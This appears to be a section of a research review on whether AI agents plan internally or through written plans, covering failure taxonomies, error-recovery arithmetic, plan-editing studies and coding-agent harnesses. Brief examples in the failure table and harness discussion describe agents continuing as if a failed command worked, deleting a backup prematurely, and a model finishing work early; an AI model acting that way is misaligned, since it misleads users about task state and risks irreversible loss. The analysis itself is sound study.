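In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined failures directly. They lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics by inserting extra steps or combining separate tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success held up fairly well with small extensions, then dropped sharply with larger ones.

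A language model sorted the failures into seven categories:

| Category | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails, but the agent continues as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The agent puts a block in the matching bowl, though the instruction asked for a mismatching one |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table has a certain column |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished transferring the data |
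| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores an earlier instruction that is still in its context |
| History error accumulation | An early table omits a filter, which distorts every later result |
| Memory limitation | Earlier observations no longer fit in the context |

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. But their main chart doesn't show that shift, because it divides the failures by domain, not by task length. Their table also lists planning errors as common to both short and long tasks, and describes only forgetting, accumulated errors and memory limits as largely specific to long tasks.

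Their definition of a planning error is also too broad to separate planning from execution. It includes bad subgoals, such as deleting the backup too early, but also single wrong actions by an agent whose overall plan was sound, which can include a syntax error or a wrong command option. For this section's purposes, those are execution errors, so even an exact figure for planning errors would overstate the failures of planning.

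The labels are only moderately reliable. Two experts labelled the same 40 failed runs and reached a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's labels matched one expert's more closely (0.84), but that shows only that it could reproduce one person's judgments. A run can also belong in several categories. An agent may make a bad plan because it has forgotten a constraint, so better memory might fix what looks like a planning error.

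Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by OpenAI's reasoning-trained o1. Repeating an action that didn't work accounted for 12 of the older model's failures and two of o1's. Poor planning or choice of tools accounted for four and six, respectively. These numbers are small, and o1 failed on a different and probably harder set of tasks, so the shares don't measure how often each model plans badly. The counts do suggest that newer models get stuck less often, and Kwa and colleagues name the ability to adapt to mistakes as a main reason for their longer horizons.

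Models still struggle with more open-ended work. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The task depends heavily on judgment, so the failure doesn't necessarily reflect poor planning.

### What better planning could contribute

Better planning can let an agent complete longer tasks without making any single step more reliable. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. If it finds a 35-step route, its chance rises to 70%. Choosing good subgoals at the start can shorten the work in this way and also avoid irreversible actions.

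Recovery from errors has an even larger effect. If an agent makes a mistake with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance of a lasting failure per step is

lasting failure rate = e × (1 − r)

If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps and repairs none of them, its 50% length is 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of them, the rate of unrepaired mistakes drops to 0.1% per step and the 50% length rises to 693 steps. The agent makes mistakes at the same rate as before, but it completes tasks ten times as long. This calculation ignores the extra steps that repairs take and assumes that repaired mistakes leave no damage.

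Recovering from an error doesn't necessarily require much foresight. An agent can read a failing test and fix the line identified in the error message while looking only one step ahead. *The Horizon Gap* cites evidence that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information, so agents may recover partly because their environments make errors obvious. Recovery is harder when an agent finds after 50 steps that its approach can't work, because it has to decide which changes to keep and what to try instead.

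Dropping a failed approach can also raise an agent's maximum success rate, which steadier execution can't do. Suppose only one of two approaches to a task will work, and the agent picks the right one half the time. If it never changes its mind, it can't succeed in more than 50% of attempts, however carefully it carries out each step. If it recognises dead ends and switches, the 50% limit no longer applies.

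METR's tasks do require such decisions. METR excludes jobs that people could easily split into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate mathematics problems. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that can be understood only from earlier attempts. An agent that merely executed independent steps more reliably would probably not get far on these tasks. But keeping track of what has already failed depends partly on memory, and none of METR's measurements separates memory from planning.

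### Crossing supplied plans with longer execution

To separate planning from execution, researchers could vary who makes the plan and how much work it takes to carry out. For example, an agent might have to update a program to use a new version of a library, changing its modules in an order that never breaks the program. The short task would have five files to change and the long one 50, with the same dependencies to work out in both. The agent would receive a correct plan in half the attempts and have to make its own in the rest.

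If the two parts are independent, then

success with own plan = chance that the plan is sound × chance of carrying it out

The success rate with a supplied plan measures the second factor. Dividing the success rate with the agent's own plan by that rate gives the first. The table shows what researchers might find before and after training on long tasks, assuming that the agent's own plan is sound half the time before training and that all files are equally hard to change.

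| Condition | Before training | After, if only execution improves | After, if only planning improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied plan, 5 files | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Supplied plan, 50 files | 35% | 82% | 35% |
| Own plan, 5 files | 45% | 49% | 81% |
| Own plan, 50 files | 17% | 41% | 31% |

A benchmark that tested only the last condition would show a large gain in both cases. When the model is given a plan, the gain remains only if execution has improved.

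The comparison needs several controls. A written plan lengthens the prompt, and Zhao's results show that even a modest increase can matter, so the other prompts need filler text of the same length. The supplied plan should contain only the order of work, because naming the faulty function would also tell the agent where the bug is. Researchers should check that the agent follows the plan. They could also have a fresh copy of the agent carry out a plan that the first copy wrote, which would show whether the plan was poor or the first copy lost track of it.

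A fixed plan can't test recovery, so some attempts should include a surprise that forces the agent to repair the plan, such as a module that doesn't work with the new library. Recording whether the agent is still on course after the first five files, in both the shorter and longer versions of the job, would also show whether the longer job makes those early steps harder.

This design would measure planning by the whole agent, so an agent whose own plans improved might only have learned to write better reasoning or keep better notes. To attribute the gain to internal planning, researchers would have to repeat the attempts with written reasoning restricted and no files for notes, then check whether the agent's first choices still suited the later work.

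## Plans that coding agents write in to-do lists and files

Removing an agent's notes for that experiment would change how most commercial coding agents work, because their developers encourage them to write plans down. The simplest way to do this is with a to-do tool, which saves a checklist with the status of each item. In a plan mode, the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything. *Planning Mode in Practice* (2026), a guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, recommends this mode for ambiguous problems and calls it wasteful for a fix to a single file. On longer jobs, agents also keep plan files and progress notes. When the context (the text a model can read at once) fills up, the harness may use compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part and continues from the summary.

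OpenAI's *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)* requires a plan file, called an ExecPlan, for any job expected to take more than about an hour. An OpenAI template copied in *AI Prompts, Patterns, and Rules* tells the agent to write the plan for a complete beginner who has only the current code and the plan, with no memory of earlier plans. *ExecPlans and PLANS.md* (2026) lists sections for progress, surprises, decisions with their reasons, and outcomes. In OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025), an ExecPlan guides the replacement of an old COBOL reporting program, and the user asks Codex to update the plan after each phase. The practice was still current in June 2026, when *The ExecPlan Pattern* described using these files with Codex's Goal Mode.

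### One job from request to handover

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a harness for jobs too long for one context. If a user asks for a copy of the messaging program Slack, an initializer agent first lists the features to build and flags whether each one passes its tests. It also creates a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which records every change to the code (AI Engineer, 2026). The feature list has more than 200 entries, according to the summary in Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. A coding agent then works in sessions. In each one it reads the notes and the Git history, builds one feature, tests it, saves the change and updates the notes.

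| Point in the job | Where the written plan is | What the network might plan internally |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Nowhere yet | Roughly which features to include |
| The initializer finishes | Feature list and progress file | Nothing that outlasts its session |
| A coding session starts | The same files, which the agent reads into its context | Which feature to build next |
| The agent builds the feature | Its visible reasoning, and a to-do list if it keeps one | Which files to change, and in what order |
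| The session ends | Updated flags, notes and Git history | Nothing that outlasts the session |

An internal plan can't carry over from one session to the next, because hidden states exist only for text in the current context. The model can form a similar plan again after reading the files. In a harness like this, an internal plan could guide the work on at most a single feature, however long the whole job takes.

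In March 2026, Anthropic described a later harness in which a planner, a builder and an evaluator communicate through files. Given a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games, the planner wrote a specification of 16 features, divided into ten sprints. Before each sprint, the builder and the evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for finishing it, and the third sprint had 27. The planner left out technical details because a mistake there would carry through to the later work. The files therefore described what to build in much more detail than how to build it, which leaves room for the builder to plan in its reasoning or internally.

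### Whether a written plan controls the actions

A to-do list proves only that the model can write a plausible list. The agent may follow it, ignore it, or have chosen its actions before writing it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans can be justifications after the fact. Researchers can test whether a plan guides the agent's actions by editing the plan and seeing whether the actions change.

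*Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies this idea to models that fill in something like a checklist before giving a verdict. In its tasks, a fixed rule determines the verdict from the checklist, so each edited checklist has one correct verdict. The researchers correct a wrong checklist or corrupt a right one, then ask for the verdict again. If the model relies on the checklist, its verdict should change to match.

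Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, ran the largest test of this kind on coding agents. They used SWE-agent, an open-source harness whose prompt gives the agent a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. In 21,120 runs with four models, they kept this plan, removed it, cut or added phases, changed the order, or repeated it every five steps. They scored how closely each run followed its plan:

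compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share in the right relative order. Fidelity falls if the agent adds phases outside the plan. For example, suppose an agent carries out all four planned phases and no others, but reproduces the bug before looking for the code. It scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91.

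All four models solved fewer problems without the plan, though the drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. Devstral-small mostly went through the same four phases anyway, and GPT-5 mini often did too, but skipped reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had internalised workflows during training. Following such a workflow need not involve internal planning, because a model can write a test out of habit without representing the patch that will follow.

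Editing the plan changed what the agents did. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, and they solved notably fewer problems. When the plan put patching before reproduction, DeepSeek-V3 often patched first, but Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models.

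Liu and colleagues also conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan. Part of their evidence comes from R1, which often failed for reasons unrelated to the plan's quality. After the cut to reproduction, R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 problems. It made the same mistake on 413 when the researchers added a summary at the end, which shouldn't affect the repair. R1 seems to have been sensitive to any change in the prompt. The results for the other models are better evidence that the plan influences the work. But the plan came from the harness and was the same for every bug, so the study doesn't show whether agents follow plans they write themselves.

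Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three open models write a plan for each task and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. On SWE-bench Verified, the models carried out every step they had declared, in order, in only 12% to 25% of runs. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share fell as plans got longer, from 22% for plans of four or five steps to 14% for six or seven, 6% for eight to ten, and 4% for more than ten.

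This decline is poor evidence that a plan's influence weakens as the work goes on, because an agent has more chances to depart from a longer plan. If the agent had a constant 72% chance of keeping to each step, the shares would be about 22%, 11%, 5% and 3%. Some departures will also have been sensible, since an agent that finds the bug somewhere unexpected ought to change its plan.

### The plan's effect on hidden states

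Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked inside the network. They asked Llama-3.1-70B for a plan at the start of simulated household tasks, then ran the model over the same history of actions and observations with and without the request and the plan. Before each action, they compared the hidden states:

difference = 1 − cos(state with plan, state without plan)

The difference averaged 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. By the second action, both histories included the model's first action and the thought it wrote with it, which the plan had already influenced, so the drop doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan. The two histories also differed in length. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, with thinking switched on, the difference instead grew over time, to about 0.13.

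Because agents copy plans into later text, the editing test is harder to run. If researchers change a to-do file in the middle of a session, the original list is still in the context, and the agent may have repeated parts of it in its reasoning. It is better to edit the file between sessions, because the next session receives only the files and the code. Researchers could swap the order of two features that don't depend on each other and see which one the agent builds first. If the agent follows the new order, the file controls that choice. If it keeps the old order, the order must come from somewhere else, such as the progress notes, the code or the agent's own habits.

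The edit also has to be plausible. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the agent that carries out the plan is told to check the plan's premises and send it back if they seem false. Such an agent may reject an absurd step even though it normally follows the plan closely. No published study appears to have run this kind of editing test on a commercial coding agent's to-do list.

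### Success rates with and without a plan

Much of the evidence on how written plans affect success comes from agents other than coding agents. In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) used one copy of Llama-3.3-70B to write plans and another to carry them out on websites. They trained the planner on worked examples, most of them generated by other models. The table shows the percentage of 165 tasks that the pair completed.

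| Planner | Untrained executor | Executor trained on similar web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 36.36% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 17.16% |
| Trained | 29.63% | 42.42% |
| Trained, with a new plan after every action | 44.24% | 48.48% |

A good plan tripled the untrained executor's success rate, and a poor one halved the trained executor's. Both results suggest that the executors used the plans. The second result is harder to interpret because the executor that worked without a planner had also learned to act without plans. The trained planner had seen examples from the same websites, so its plans may have helped by providing knowledge of the sites as well as an order of steps. A planner that rewrites the plan after every action also sees each new page, so it comes close to choosing the next action itself.

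Oota and colleagues compared plans that the agent was free to ignore with plans that the software enforced. Enforcement raised success from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The best method on the household tasks carried out several candidate plans and had a judge pick the best result, so some of that gain may come from extra attempts.

Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when a harness deletes old messages. Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of household runs with its full history and 22.0% when it could see only the system prompt and the four latest messages. When it could also see the plan, it completed 20.7%. Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they give no margin of error, but the plan clearly did not make up for the lost history. The agent also needed to know what it had already seen and done. Progress notes in an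 ExecPlan record this, so they could help an agent even if the list of future steps did not.

No published study appears to have removed only the to-do tool or plan file from a commercial coding agent and reported success rates with and without it. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares whole harnesses. In one pairing, the median number of tool calls per session was 90.5 with the neutral harness and 44.5 with the native one. Sessions hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 attempts with the neutral harness, compared with one for the native harness. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from how they handle plans. Anthropic removed components of its March 2026 harness one at a time, but it reported its impressions of the resulting programs rather than success rates.

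### Agents that learn when to write a plan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained agents to decide when to plan. Their main environment was Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. At each step, the agent could write a new plan before its action or write only the action. The latest plan stayed in its context.

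The first test used Llama-3.3-70B without further training. It scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it wrote a plan every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. In a separate task, finding a route through a partly hidden graph, the agent that always planned backtracked most often, which suggests that it kept changing its plan.

They then trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Some were first trained to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model, with its plans either included or removed and its actions unchanged. The table shows the copies' average scores.

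| Training | Never writes plans | Decides when to write plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Without examples to imitate, planning made the agent worse. After imitation, reinforcement learning raised the score of the agent that could write plans by 0.044 and the score of the agent that couldn't by 0.012. We might expect a larger gain for the second agent if reinforcement learning had taught it to plan internally instead. This is weak evidence about larger models, because an 8-billion-parameter model may have little capacity for internal planning and the training was short by commercial standards.

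Reinforcement learning also seems to have made the agent's actions follow the plan more closely. When a person wrote the plans, the agent trained with reinforcement learning could collect a diamond, the game's final goal, though the published example took about 20 attempts. No agent collected one without human plans, and the agent trained only by imitation failed to do so even with them. Even after reinforcement learning, the agent completed only 20% of its own plans within 15 steps, according to a judge model, up from 16% before.

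Paglieri and colleagues then penalised the agent for every token of plan it wrote. It wrote fewer and shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that a well-trained agent internalises its planning. That is possible, but the penalty may only have removed text that didn't help the agent, or the agent may have learned good reactions to common situations, such as looking for food when hungry. They did not examine its hidden states. A useful further test would be to stop the penalised agent from writing any plans. If its score fell, the few plans it still wrote were helping.

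### Training the planning into the weights

Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) say in *CHIME* that training planners "internalizes planning capability into model parameters", and give *Plan-and-Act* as an example. The planner in *Plan-and-Act* does hold the skill of planning in its weights, but it still writes out the plan for each task for another model to read. Improvements in written plans are therefore not evidence of internal planning.

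Trained planners don't always help either. Ye and colleagues tested TodoEvolve, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model that designs a planning system for each task. It averaged 29.5% with Qwen3.5-Flash and 30.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash across four benchmarks of general agent tasks, compared with 30.8% and 33.0% for the same models with no explicit plan. Ye and colleagues' own method, which keeps written lessons about planning and execution from earlier tasks, reached 34.9% and 39.0%. Without those lessons, the Qwen version scored 31.7%, so writing a plan first apparently added less than a point by itself. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) checked plans and actions against formal models of the tasks, and also found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures make language models competent planners.

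### Harness features that newer models did without

Developers have also removed parts of their harnesses as models improved. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that a harness encodes assumptions about what Claude can't do, and that these can go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be nearing the limit of its context, so Anthropic cleared the context at intervals and passed the work on through files. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, and Anthropic dropped the context resets from its March 2026 harness. With Opus 4.6 it also dropped the sprints. The builder then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program without anyone dividing up the job for it.

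The removal of the sprints is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 had learned to do internally the planning that they used to provide. Anthropic kept the planner, because without it the builder started work with no specification and produced programs with fewer features. The list of what to build therefore stayed in a file, and only the division into sprints disappeared. The builder could have worked out its own order in its visible reasoning, or it could have gone back to the specification after each feature and picked the next one, which takes almost no foresight. Opus 4.6 was also better than its predecessor at finding information in a long context, which would make rereading the specification more reliable. The end of the resets is even weaker evidence of planning, because the resets dealt mainly with a model that stopped too soon.

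The same doubt applies to any agent that stops writing to-do lists after training. To find where the planning went, researchers could remove the to-do tool from both the old and new versions and look for mentions of later steps in their written reasoning. If the planning has moved into that reasoning, the new version should mention later steps more often, and editing those sentences should change what it does. If the network now does the planning internally, the new version should still choose good early steps when researchers also restrict its written reasoning.

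Good early steps could also come from habit, as they seem to for Devstral-small, so the tasks should include some where the usual order of work fails. For example, running the tests might erase data that the agent has to keep. An agent that plans ahead would copy the data first, while one that works from habit would go straight to running the tests.
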